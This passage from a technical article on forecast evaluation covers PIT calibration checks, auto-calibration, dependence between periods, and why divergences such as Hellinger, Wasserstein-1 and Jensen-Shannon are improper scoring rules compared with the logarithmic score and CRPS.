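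The distributions have exactly the right variance, but people would usually conclude from this histogram that they are too narrow. Widening them would hide the real fault. Recalibration methods, such as those of Wu and Griffin and of *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019), reshape new forecasts according to the distribution of past PITs. With a long enough record, a single such correction would turn the sign-biased forecast into $N(-\mu_t, 5)$. Its PITs would then be exactly uniform, but it would still predict low values whenever high ones were likely.

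### Flat histograms from wrong forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 periods with the other four artificial forecasters. All four PIT histograms were nearly flat, and interval coverage was also close to its target.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 50% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
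| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

Only the ideal forecaster issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster passes because it issues $N(0, 2)$ every time, and the outcomes over all periods follow that distribution.

The unfocused forecaster passes because its errors in opposite directions cancel exactly. When $\tau_t = 1$, its cumulative distribution function at a distance $x$ above $\mu_t$ is $A(x) = \tfrac12[\Phi(x) + \Phi(x-1)]$. When $\tau_t = -1$, it is $B(x) = \tfrac12[\Phi(x) + \Phi(x+1)]$. These are the same curve one unit apart, since $B(x-1) = A(x)$. If the quantile at level $p$ is at $x$ in the first case, it is therefore at $x - 1$ in the second. The share of outcomes below the quantile, averaged over both cases, is

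$$\tfrac12\,[\Phi(x) + \Phi(x-1)] = A(x) = p.$$

For Hamill's forecaster, the errors cancel only approximately. The lowest tenth of the histogram contains 21.7% of PITs for the student who forecasts too high, 3.7% for the student who forecasts too low, and 4.8% for the student whose distribution is too wide. The average is 10.1%, compared with 10% for a flat histogram. The first two students' sloping histograms combine into a shallow U, and the third student's hump fills the middle.

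Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the cumulative distribution of these PITs is never more than 0.0032 from uniform. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a common test of uniformity, rejects at the 5% level when the largest gap exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of periods. That threshold falls to 0.0032 at about 180,000 periods, or almost 500 years of daily forecasts.

All this depends on how the artificial outcomes arise, but a dishonest forecaster can pass the test with any data. *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) describes a forecaster who draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 each period, then gives probability $u$ to an impossibly low value and $1 - u$ to an impossibly high one. The outcome always falls between the two, so each period's PIT equals $u$. These PITs are uniform and independent, although the forecasts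 contain no information about the outcome. Anyone who looked at such a forecast would see that it was worthless, but Taylor points out that nobody may look when a forecasting competition has many methods or series.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes, and the width of the prediction intervals is a simple measure of it. The evaluator first checks calibration, then prefers the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest distributions. In the simulation this is the ideal forecaster, whose 90% intervals are 3.29 wide on average. The order matters because the sign-biased forecaster's intervals are just as narrow.

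Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts* (2011), object that the simulation is unrealistic for time series. In an example they consider more realistic, existing statistical methods do tell the forecasts apart, and they conclude that sharpness is unnecessary as a separate criterion. But the cancellation can also occur in data with a history. Arnold and colleagues put the unfocused forecaster in a random walk, where each outcome is the previous one plus new noise. Each PIT depends only on the new noise and a new coin toss, so the PITs are still uniform and independent.

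More seriously, a forecaster with a flat PIT histogram can be sharper than the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues give a way to construct such cases. Suppose that volatile days, with outcomes from $N(0, 1)$, alternate with calm days, with outcomes from $N(0, 0.0625)$. On volatile days the forecaster issues an equal mixture of $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 0.25)$, and on calm days the same distribution shrunk by half. The forecasts are too narrow on volatile days and too wide on calm ones, and these errors cancel exactly in the PIT histogram. Yet the forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions. Choosing the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram would therefore favor this one over the ideal one, so the calibration check has to be stricter.

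### Auto-calibration

A stricter check asks whether the forecaster is right each time it issues a particular distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if

$$F(y) = P(Y \le y \mid F) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, for each distribution they issue, the outcomes in the periods when they issued it follow that distribution. This is a strictly stronger condition than a uniform PIT.

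The forecaster for volatile and calm days fails this check immediately because it issues a different distribution on each kind of day. Hamill's forecaster also fails. Its distributions have a variance of either 1 or 1.69, so the evaluator can group them by width, much as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* suggests sorting forecasts by predicted uncertainty. The 90% intervals contain 86% of outcomes in the narrow group and 97% in the wide group, a difference of about two standard errors with only 100 periods.

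Splitting the unfocused forecaster's record by the sign of its median shows that 57% of outcomes fall below the median when it is positive and 43% when it is negative. A split by interval width would show nothing, because all the intervals are equally wide.

Adding other overall checks to the PIT does not make up for the lack of conditioning. In an example from Gneiting and Resin, there are three possible outcomes and three equally common situations:

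| Situation | Forecast for low, medium and high | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| Second | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| Third | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecast is wrong in all three situations, yet its PITs are uniform. It is also marginally calibrated, meaning that the average forecast matches the overall frequency of each outcome.

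The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated, since it always issues the same distribution and the outcomes follow it. Sharpness is therefore still useful for distinguishing it from the ideal forecaster. Tsyplakov (2011), in a comment also titled *Evaluating density forecasts*, shows why it is safe to compare auto-calibrated forecasters by sharpness. Under a proper scoring rule, an auto-calibrated forecaster's expected penalty equals the average of $S(F_t, F_t)$, the expected penalty if the outcome is drawn from $F_t$. This average depends only on the forecasts, so it can measure sharpness. For squared error, $S(F_t, F_t)$ is the variance of $F_t$. Since the ideal forecaster has the lowest expected penalty, it is also the sharpest auto-calibrated forecaster by this measure.

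Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove a similar result for any body of information. A forecast that uses only that information is the best possible forecast given that information if and only if its PIT is uniform and independent of the information. An evaluator can therefore split the record by anything the forecaster knew, including the forecast itself, and check that the PIT is uniform in each part. Taylor's remedy for the dishonest forecaster applies this idea by testing whether the PIT is related to the forecast's median. The dishonest forecaster's PIT and median are strongly related, because a low $u$ puts the median at the impossibly high value.

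These conditional checks need more data. Real forecasters rarely issue the same distribution twice, so the evaluator has to group similar forecasts. Sorting 200 periods into five groups by median, and each of those into five by width, leaves eight periods in each group, too few for a useful histogram. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) note in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that auto-calibration can be tested statistically but is hard to assess with diagnostic plots, so evaluators usually check weaker properties that it implies.

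Even one well-chosen condition can reveal a fault in real forecasts. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (2020) reports a quantile forecast for Nuremberg that showed evidence of a fault in a conditional test but not in an unconditional one.

### Dependence between periods

The PITs of correct one-step-ahead forecasts are independent, for the same reason that outcomes fall above or below correct medians like coin tosses. Correlation between PITs suggests that the forecaster is not making full use of the past, but a lack of correlation is weaker evidence that the forecaster is doing so. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value depends on the last through a formula that scrambles it. A forecaster who issues $N(0, 1)$ every time gets uniform PITs, and ordinary tests find no dependence between them, but someone who knew the formula could forecast far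 more precisely.

For forecasts $k$ steps ahead, even the PITs of an ideal forecaster can be correlated at lags up to $k - 1$. Suppose that every week a forecaster predicts a random walk four weeks ahead. Each forecast error is the sum of four weekly shocks, and consecutive errors share three of them. The correlation between errors is 0.75 at a lag of one week, 0.5 at two, 0.25 at three and zero at longer lags.

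This makes ordinary tests unreliable. In the random walk, the variance of the number of outcomes below the median is about three times what it would be with independent periods. Over a long record, a test designed to reject 5% of correct forecasters will reject about 26% of them. The same problem affects tests of the whole PIT histogram. Graziani and colleagues note that strong correlations between PITs are not unusual.

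A simple solution is to test only every $k$-th forecast, but this discards most of the data. Hamill similarly advises using samples that are far enough apart in time and space to count as independent. Other tests keep all the forecasts and allow for the correlation. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) describes one for rank histograms.

A forecast's faults may also change over time. Arnold and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If the model's bias reverses halfway through, the histogram for the full year may look flat. But if she notices an obvious bias at six months and decides to test then, an ordinary test is no longer valid, because she chose when to test based on the data.

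They solve this with e-values, which work like bets against the forecaster. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each period by a factor that averages at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, the factor could be 1.5 when the PIT is below one half and 0.5 when it is above. If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check every day and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches that level. If 70% of outcomes fall below the forecast median, this bet typically takes about 40 periods to reach 20 units. For forecasts $k$ steps ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) describes running $k$ separate bets, each on every $k$-th period, and averaging the results.

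## Measuring a divergence from a forecast to a single outcome

Quantile checks need many periods before they show anything. To score the whole forecast in each period, an evaluator can treat the outcome as a point mass and calculate its divergence from the forecast. There are many divergences, and all of them are zero if the forecaster put all the probability on the value that occurred.

But the forecaster doesn't know the outcome in advance, so we need to consider the average divergence over the possible outcomes. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call a divergence 1-proper if no forecast has a lower average than the true distribution. The divergence from the forecast to the outcome is then a proper scoring rule. We can therefore test any divergence as we tested the absolute-distance rule $|p - y|$, which favours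 false certainty.

### Outcomes in categories

Suppose the outcome falls into one of several categories, such as below-normal, normal or above-normal rainfall. The forecast gives them probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and category $k$ occurs. Written as a distribution, the outcome has $q_k = 1$ and $q_i = 0$ for every other category $i$.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the outcome to the forecast is

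$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} = 1 \times \log\frac{1}{p_k} = -\log p_k,$$

because every term with $q_i = 0$ vanishes. This is the logarithmic score. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.36 if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 70%, 2.30 if it gave 10%, and infinite if it gave zero.

In the other direction, the sum is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which divides by zero for every category that did not occur. The sum is infinite unless the forecast gave the observed outcome a probability of 1, so it can't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

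The squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$(1 - p_k)^2 + \sum_{i \ne k} p_i^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is the Brier score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it equals $2(p - y)^2$, and many authors leave out the 2. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) leaves out the constant 1 instead. Neither omission affects how forecasters rank.

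Three other common divergences reduce to simple functions of $p_k$. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is $1 - p_k$. The squared Hellinger distance, half the sum of the squared differences between their square roots, is $1 - \sqrt{p_k}$. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2/p_i$, is $1/p_k - 1$.

### Outcomes on a scale

These measures cannot distinguish between density forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature. A forecast with a density gives zero probability to any exact value, so its total variation and squared Hellinger distance from the outcome are always 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is always infinite.

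Narrow bins solve this problem for the logarithmic score. In the earlier temperature example, the forecast has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and it assigns probability 0.0065 to a 0.1 °C bin around the outcome of 23 °C. The penalty is 5.04, the sum of 2.74 from minus the logarithm of the density and 2.30 from minus the logarithm of the bin width. The second term is the same for every forecast, so the evaluator can drop it and use $-\log f(y)$.

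Other measures use the cumulative distribution function, which for a point mass at $y$ is a step from 0 to 1. The integrated squared gap between the forecast's function and this step is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. For any threshold $x$, the squared gap is the Brier score, without the factor of 2, for the event that the outcome is at most $x$. The CRPS adds up these penalties over all thresholds.

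If we integrate the absolute gap instead of the squared one, we get the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When the other distribution is a point mass at $y$, all of the forecast's probability has to move to $y$, so the distance is $\mathbb{E}|X - y|$, where $X$ is a random draw from the forecast.

The CRPS has a similar form:

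$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X'$ is a second, independent draw from the forecast. In the temperature example, draws from the forecast are on average 3.12 °C from the outcome and 2.26 °C from each other. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore 3.12 °C and the CRPS is 1.99 °C. For a forecaster who simply says 20 °C, both measures equal the absolute error of 3 °C.

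### The best report under each measure

Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.7. The expected squared Hellinger distance for a report of $p$ is

$$0.7\,(1 - \sqrt{p}) + 0.3\,(1 - \sqrt{1 - p}).$$

The expected penalty is lowest when $(1-p)/p = (0.3/0.7)^2$, which gives $p = 0.845$. Reporting 0.845 gives an expected penalty of 0.238, compared with 0.250 for the honest report of 0.7. The table gives the best report under each measure.

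| Measure | Value once the outcome is known | Best report if the true probability is 0.7 | Best report in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, outcome to forecast (logarithmic score) | $-\log p_k$ | 0.7 | The true distribution |
| Kullback-Leibler, forecast to outcome | Infinite unless $p_k = 1$ | None | None, unless the outcome is certain |
| Squared Euclidean distance (Brier score) | $1 - 2p_k + \sum_i p_i^2$ | 0.7 | The true distribution |
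| Chi-squared | $1/p_k - 1$ | 0.604 | Square roots of the true probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | $1 - \sqrt{p_k}$ | 0.845 | Squares of the true probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Total variation | $1 - p_k$ | 1 | Certainty of the most likely category |
| Integrated squared gap (CRPS) | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X - y\rvert - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lvert X - X'\rvert$ | 0.7 | The true distribution |
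| Wasserstein-1 | $\mathbb{E}\lvert X - y\rvert$ | 1 | A point mass at the true median |

The errors can be large. If the true temperature distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the evaluator uses narrow bins, the best report under the squared Hellinger distance has a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. Under the chi-squared divergence it is 2.8 °C. An evaluator would therefore prefer a forecaster who was overconfident by that amount under the Hellinger distance, or underconfident by that amount under the chi-squared divergence, to one who reported the true distribution.

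Taking the square root of a measure can also change the best report. The climate scientist T. N. Palmer proposed using the unsquared Hellinger distance to compare climate models with data. Against a single outcome, this distance equals $\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{p_k}}$, and the best report for a true probability of 0.7 becomes 1. In an example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 25%, but a report of 10% has an expected distance of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the honest report of 25%.

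For the Wasserstein-1 distance and the CRPS, we can find the best forecast one threshold at a time. Under the Wasserstein-1 distance, the penalty at each threshold $x$ is the absolute difference between the forecast probability $F(x)$ that the outcome is at most $x$ and the result, which is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The best $F(x)$ is therefore 0 wherever the true probability $G(x)$ is below one half and 1 wherever it is above, so the best forecast puts all its probability on the true median. Under the CRPS, the penalty is the squared difference, which is lowest on average at $F(x) = G(x)$.

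In the temperature example, if the forecast is correct, its expected Wasserstein-1 distance from the outcome is 2.26 °C. Replacing it with the single value 20 °C reduces the expected distance to 1.60 °C. The expected CRPS is better for the full distribution, at 1.13 °C, than for the single value, at 1.60 °C.

Brehmer and Gneiting give a formula for the best report under other powers of the gap. If the true probability is 0.7, the best report is 0.845 with a power of 1.5 and 0.604 with a power of 3. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove that the square is the only power without this kind of bias. They also trained a neural network to predict the year a song was written. Minimising the CRPS gave the lowest root mean squared error and even the lowest Wasserstein distance, while minimising the Wasserstein distance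 to individual outcomes gave significantly worse predictions.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, can favor a wrong forecast over the correct one. For a continuous forecast, it equals the larger of the PIT and one minus the PIT, so a correct forecast averages three quarters. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues consider an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast that gives equal probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1, and none to anything else, gets a distance of only one half for every outcome in between. Replacing 0 and 1 in that forecast with minus and plus a million would make no difference. As they point out, this is a problem for ranking forecasts but not necessarily for hypothesis tests, which also use this distance.

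For densities, total variation leads to the linear score, $-f(y)$, if we use narrow bins and drop the constants. Brehmer and Gneiting show that no best report exists under this score. A forecaster who believes the outcome is normally distributed can always lower the expected penalty by concentrating the forecast more tightly around the peak of that distribution.

### Correcting for the forecast's own spread

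Total variation and the Wasserstein-1 distance have the same fault because both equal the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. That distance is $|x - y|$ for Wasserstein-1, and for total variation it is 0 if the two categories match and 1 if they differ. A forecaster can therefore minimize the expected distance by putting all the probability on the single value expected to be closest to the outcome. Spreading probability over other values can only raise the expected distance or leave it unchanged.

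The measure $(y - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the forecast's mean and variance, has the same fault. Statisticians have used it to choose between Bayesian models. It equals the expected squared distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, which is also the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Brehmer and Gneiting note that, under this measure, the best forecast to report has the correct mean and zero variance.

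The solution is to subtract half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. If $h(x, y)$ is the distance between two values, the corrected penalty is

$$S(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\,h(X, y) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,h(X, X').$$

With $h(x,y) = |x - y|$ this is the CRPS. The zero-or-one distance gives half the Brier score, and the squared distance gives $(y - \mu)^2$, the squared error of the mean. All three are kernel scores, in Waghmare and Ziegel's terminology.

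To see why the correction works, let $Y$ and $Y'$ be independent draws from the true distribution $G$. The expected extra penalty for issuing $F$ instead of $G$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,h(X, Y) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,h(X, X') - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,h(Y, Y').$$

The score is proper if the extra penalty is never negative, so draws from two different distributions must be at least as far apart, on average, as draws from the same distribution. All three distances above meet this condition. With the squared distance, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because the extra penalty is zero whenever the two means are equal.

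Changing the point mass instead of the forecast's penalty can introduce a new bias. One proposal for dealing with measurement error replaces the step function in the CRPS with a smooth curve centred on the observation. Suppose the readings follow a normal distribution with a variance of 4, and the evaluator replaces each reading with a normal distribution centred on it with a variance of 1. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the forecast with the best average score then has a variance of 5, the sum of the two, although the variance of the readings is only 4. For a forecaster who predicts the true value rather than the reading, they suggest adding the measurement error to the forecast before calculating the ordinary CRPS.

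### Scores that use only the outcome's probability

The logarithmic score, total variation, squared Hellinger distance and chi-squared divergence all depend only on $p_k$, the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. This is true of every phi-divergence, a large family that includes all four. For a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1) = 0$, the phi-divergence from $q$ to $p$ is $\sum_i p_i\,\varphi(q_i/p_i)$. When $q$ is a point mass on category $k$, this becomes

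$$p_k\,\varphi(1/p_k) + (1 - p_k)\,\varphi(0).$$

A score is local if it depends only on $p_k$ and on which category occurred. With three or more categories, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local score. Dawid and colleagues credit this result to José Bernardo (1979), and Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, trace a version of it to a 1972 paper by Fischer.

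There is a short argument for smooth scores. Let the penalty be $s(p_k)$ and the true probabilities be $g_1, g_2, \dots$. If the forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from category $j$ to category $i$, the expected penalty changes at the rate $g_i\,s'(p_i) - g_j\,s'(p_j)$. This must be zero at the honest report, so

$$g_i\,s'(g_i) = g_j\,s'(g_j).$$

With three or more categories, $g_i$ and $g_j$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, so $p\,s'(p)$ must have the same value at both. If two probabilities add up to 1 or more, we can pair each with the same very small third probability, so $p\,s'(p)$ must have the same value at those two as well. It is therefore constant, and the penalty must have the form $s(p) = -\lambda \log p + b$, where $\lambda$ is positive and $b$ is any constant.

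With only two categories, the probabilities must be $p$ and $1 - p$, so the condition is much weaker. For example, $(1 - p_k)^2$, which is half the Brier score for two categories, satisfies it but fails with three categories. If the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the report with the best expected score under $(1 - p_k)^2$ is about 61%, 35% and 3%. The full Brier score avoids this because it also includes the squared probabilities of the other categories.

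People disagree about whether a score should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose three forecasters all give a 50% chance of below-normal rainfall, which then occurs. A local score rates them equally. The ranked probability score in the table, which is the version of the CRPS for ordered categories, can rate them differently. It adds up the squared gaps between the cumulative probabilities of the forecast and the outcome, so it also depends on how each forecaster divided the other 50% among the remaining categories.

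| Forecast for below normal, normal and above normal | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 50%, 10%, 40% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The logarithmic score is the same for all three forecasts. The ranked probability score is lowest for the forecast that put most of its remaining probability on the neighbouring category. The Brier score is lowest for the forecast that divided the remaining probability evenly, a preference that is harder to justify when the categories are ordered.

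*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for a local score, suggesting that it might seem unreasonable for a score to depend on anything except the probability given to the actual outcome. The opposing argument is that, if rainfall turns out below normal, a forecast of normal rainfall was closer to the truth than a forecast of above-normal rainfall. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, consider the choice "ultimately subjective". Both kinds of score can be strictly proper, so the choice affects how imperfect forecasts compare but not which forecast is best.

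The difference is especially large when the outcome is far in the tail of the forecast. If the temperature forecaster had used a standard deviation of 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C, the logarithmic score for the outcome of 23 °C would have risen from 2.7 to 18.2, but the CRPS only from 2.0 °C to 2.7 °C. One such day could noticeably raise a year's average logarithmic score. This sensitivity is useful if the evaluator wants to penalize overconfidence, but less so if the outcome might be a recording error.

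For continuous outcomes, Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, confirm that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that uses just the density at the outcome. More become possible if the score can also use the density's slope and curvature there. An example is the Hyvärinen score,

$$S(F, y) = \frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log f(y) + \frac12\left(\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y)\right)^2.$$

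Multiplying the density by a constant does not change this score, so modellers can use the score when they know the shape of a density but can't calculate the constant that makes its total probability 1.

### Symmetric divergences

Every proper score has its own divergence, the expected extra penalty for issuing $F$ when the true distribution is $G$:

$$d(F, G) = S(F, G) - S(G, G).$$

For the logarithmic score, this is $\sum_i g_i \log(g_i/p_i)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel give it in this order, as do Krüger and colleagues. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also link the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the logarithmic score, but their printed formula reverses the two distributions. Applied literally to single outcomes, that formula gives infinity for almost every forecast.

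Kullback-Leibler is the only phi-divergence that is the divergence of a proper score, a result that Waghmare and Ziegel attribute to Imre Csiszár. Jiao and colleagues prove that this holds even with two categories. In that case, some other phi-divergences also give proper scores when measured against a point mass, but they are not the divergences of those scores. For example, summing $(q_i - p_i)^2/q_i$ over the categories where $q_i$ exceeds $p_i$ gives $(1 - p_k)^2$ when $q$ is a point mass on outcome $k$. The expected extra penalty under that score is $(g - p)^2$, where $g$ is the event's true probability, and this differs from the original phi-divergence.

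The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, since swapping the two distributions changes its value. The CRPS has a symmetric divergence, $\int (F(x) - G(x))^2\,dx$, as does every other kernel score. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that no other proper score has one if the forecaster is allowed to issue point masses, an honest forecast has a finite expected penalty, and the score changes continuously, in a technical sense, as one forecast blends into another.

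A well-known score for densities, $-2f(y) + \int f(x)^2\,dx$, has the symmetric divergence $\int (f(x) - g(x))^2\,dx$ but is not a kernel score. The theorem doesn't apply to this score because it requires a score that allows point masses, and a point mass has no density.

Waghmare and Ziegel show that, apart from multiplication by a constant, the CRPS is the only kernel score for single numbers that treats every part of the scale alike and changes in proportion to the units of measurement.

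A divergence need not be symmetric to judge forecasts, because the forecast and the outcome have different roles. The logarithmic score is strictly proper even though its divergence, Kullback-Leibler, is not symmetric. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a phi-divergence, so it is not the divergence of any proper score, although it is symmetric and, unlike Kullback-Leibler, never infinite.

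## Jensen-Shannon divergence against a single outcome

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, appeals to people who want something like the Kullback-Leibler divergence without its infinities. To calculate it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$, we average them into an equal mixture, $M = \tfrac12(P + Q)$, and then average their Kullback-Leibler divergences from that mixture:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

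Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a value from $P$ if it lands heads and from $Q$ if it lands tails, and shows us only the value. The JSD is the average amount of information the value gives us about the coin. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, we learn nothing and the JSD is zero. If they never produce the same value, we always know how the coin landed and the JSD is at its maximum, $\log 2$, which is 0.693 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

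permetrics' *JSD*, a documentation page for a library of error measures, lists the usual attractions. The JSD is symmetric and always finite, and its square root is a true metric, which means that going from $P$ to $R$ by way of $Q$ is never shorter than going directly. These are good properties for comparing two known distributions, but none of them guarantees that the JSD is a proper score when one of the two is a point mass on the outcome.

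### The formula for one outcome

Suppose category $k$ occurs and the forecast gave it probability $p$. The mixture gives category $k$ a probability of $(1+p)/2$ and gives every other category half of its forecast probability. The divergence from the outcome to the mixture is therefore

$$\log\frac{2}{1+p},$$

and the divergence from the forecast to the mixture is

$$p\log\frac{2p}{1+p} + (1-p)\log 2.$$

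Averaging the two gives

$$J(p) = \log 2 + \tfrac12\bigl[\,p\log p - (1+p)\log(1+p)\,\bigr].$$

| Probability given to the outcome | JSD | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.526 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.665 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.689 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 0.693 | Infinite |

Both measures fall as $p$ rises, so they rank forecasters in the same order in any single period. Their rankings can differ when the evaluator averages over periods, because they space the penalties differently. Under the JSD, a forecaster who gave the outcome a 1% chance scores almost as badly as one who gave it no chance.

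### The report with the lowest expected JSD

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, the honest report has an expected JSD of $0.7\,J(0.7) + 0.3\,J(0.3) = 0.185$, but a report of about 0.82 has the lowest possible expected JSD, 0.179. The JSD is therefore improper. Every report between 0.70 and about 0.92 scores better than the honest one, although a report of 1 scores worse, at 0.208.

For any number of categories with true probabilities $g_1, g_2, \dots$, we can find the best report by moving a tiny amount of probability from one category to another. The slope of the penalty is $J'(p) = \tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1+p}$, so nothing is left to gain once $g_k\log(1 + 1/p_k)$ has the same value in every category. Calling that value $c$ gives

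$$p_k = \frac{1}{e^{c/g_k} - 1},$$

where $c$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, $c$ is 0.473 and the best report is 63.5%, 26.1% and 10.4%. Its expected JSD is 0.289, compared with 0.295 for the truth.

These differences look minor, but the distortion grows quickly as an event becomes rarer.

| True probability of the event | Best report | Expected JSD of the honest report | Expected JSD of the best report |
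|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 18% | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| 20% | 5.9% | 0.144 | 0.133 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.085 | 0.069 |
| 1% | About $10^{-30}$ | 0.010 | 0.007 |

If the true probability of a flood is 10%, a forecaster who honestly reports 10% receives a penalty of 0.036 when there is no flood and 0.526 when there is one. A forecaster who rules out a flood receives no penalty when there is none, and a penalty only 0.168 higher than the honest forecaster's when there is one. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the honest forecast adds 0.032 to the average penalty when there is no flood and removes only 0.017 when there is one. The forecaster can therefore expect a lower penalty by reporting almost no chance of a flood.

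Taking the square root of the JSD makes it a metric but worsens its bias towards overconfidence, as it does for the Hellinger distance, so that the score favours reports of certainty. With natural logarithms and a true probability of 0.7, the honest report has an expected Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.415, while a report of 1 has an expected distance of 0.250, the lowest of any report.

### Bins and smoothing

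The JSD between a continuous forecast and a single outcome is always $\log 2$, because the forecast gives the exact outcome zero probability. To get a useful number, the evaluator has to divide the scale into bins or spread the outcome over a range of values.

The bin width then strongly affects the result. In the table, the outcome is 0 and lies at the centre of its bin. One forecaster issued $N(0, 1)$, centred on the outcome, and the other issued $N(2, 1)$, centred two standard deviations away.

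| Bin width | JSD for $N(0,1)$ | JSD for $N(2,1)$ | Difference in JSD | Difference in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.577 | 0.292 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.629 | 0.204 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.609 | 0.676 | 0.068 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.011 | 2.00 |

The bad forecast in wide bins gets a lower JSD than the good forecast in bins a tenth as wide, so a JSD of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing the bins. As the bins narrow, the difference between the two forecasters shrinks toward zero under the JSD but approaches 2 under the logarithmic score. Moving the bin from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0 and 1 also raises the JSD for $N(0,1)$ from 0.285 to 0.313.

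Bin width also changes which forecast has the lowest expected JSD. Suppose tomorrow's maximum temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C. With bins of 1 °C centred on whole degrees, the forecast with the lowest expected JSD has a standard deviation of about 1.2 °C. With bins of 0.1 °C, that standard deviation falls to about 0.9 °C, and it keeps shrinking slowly as the bins get narrower. A forecaster who halves the correct standard deviation to 1 °C has an expected JSD of 0.475 with the wider bins, lower than the 0.487 for the true distribution. That forecaster's 90% intervals would contain only 59% of outcomes.

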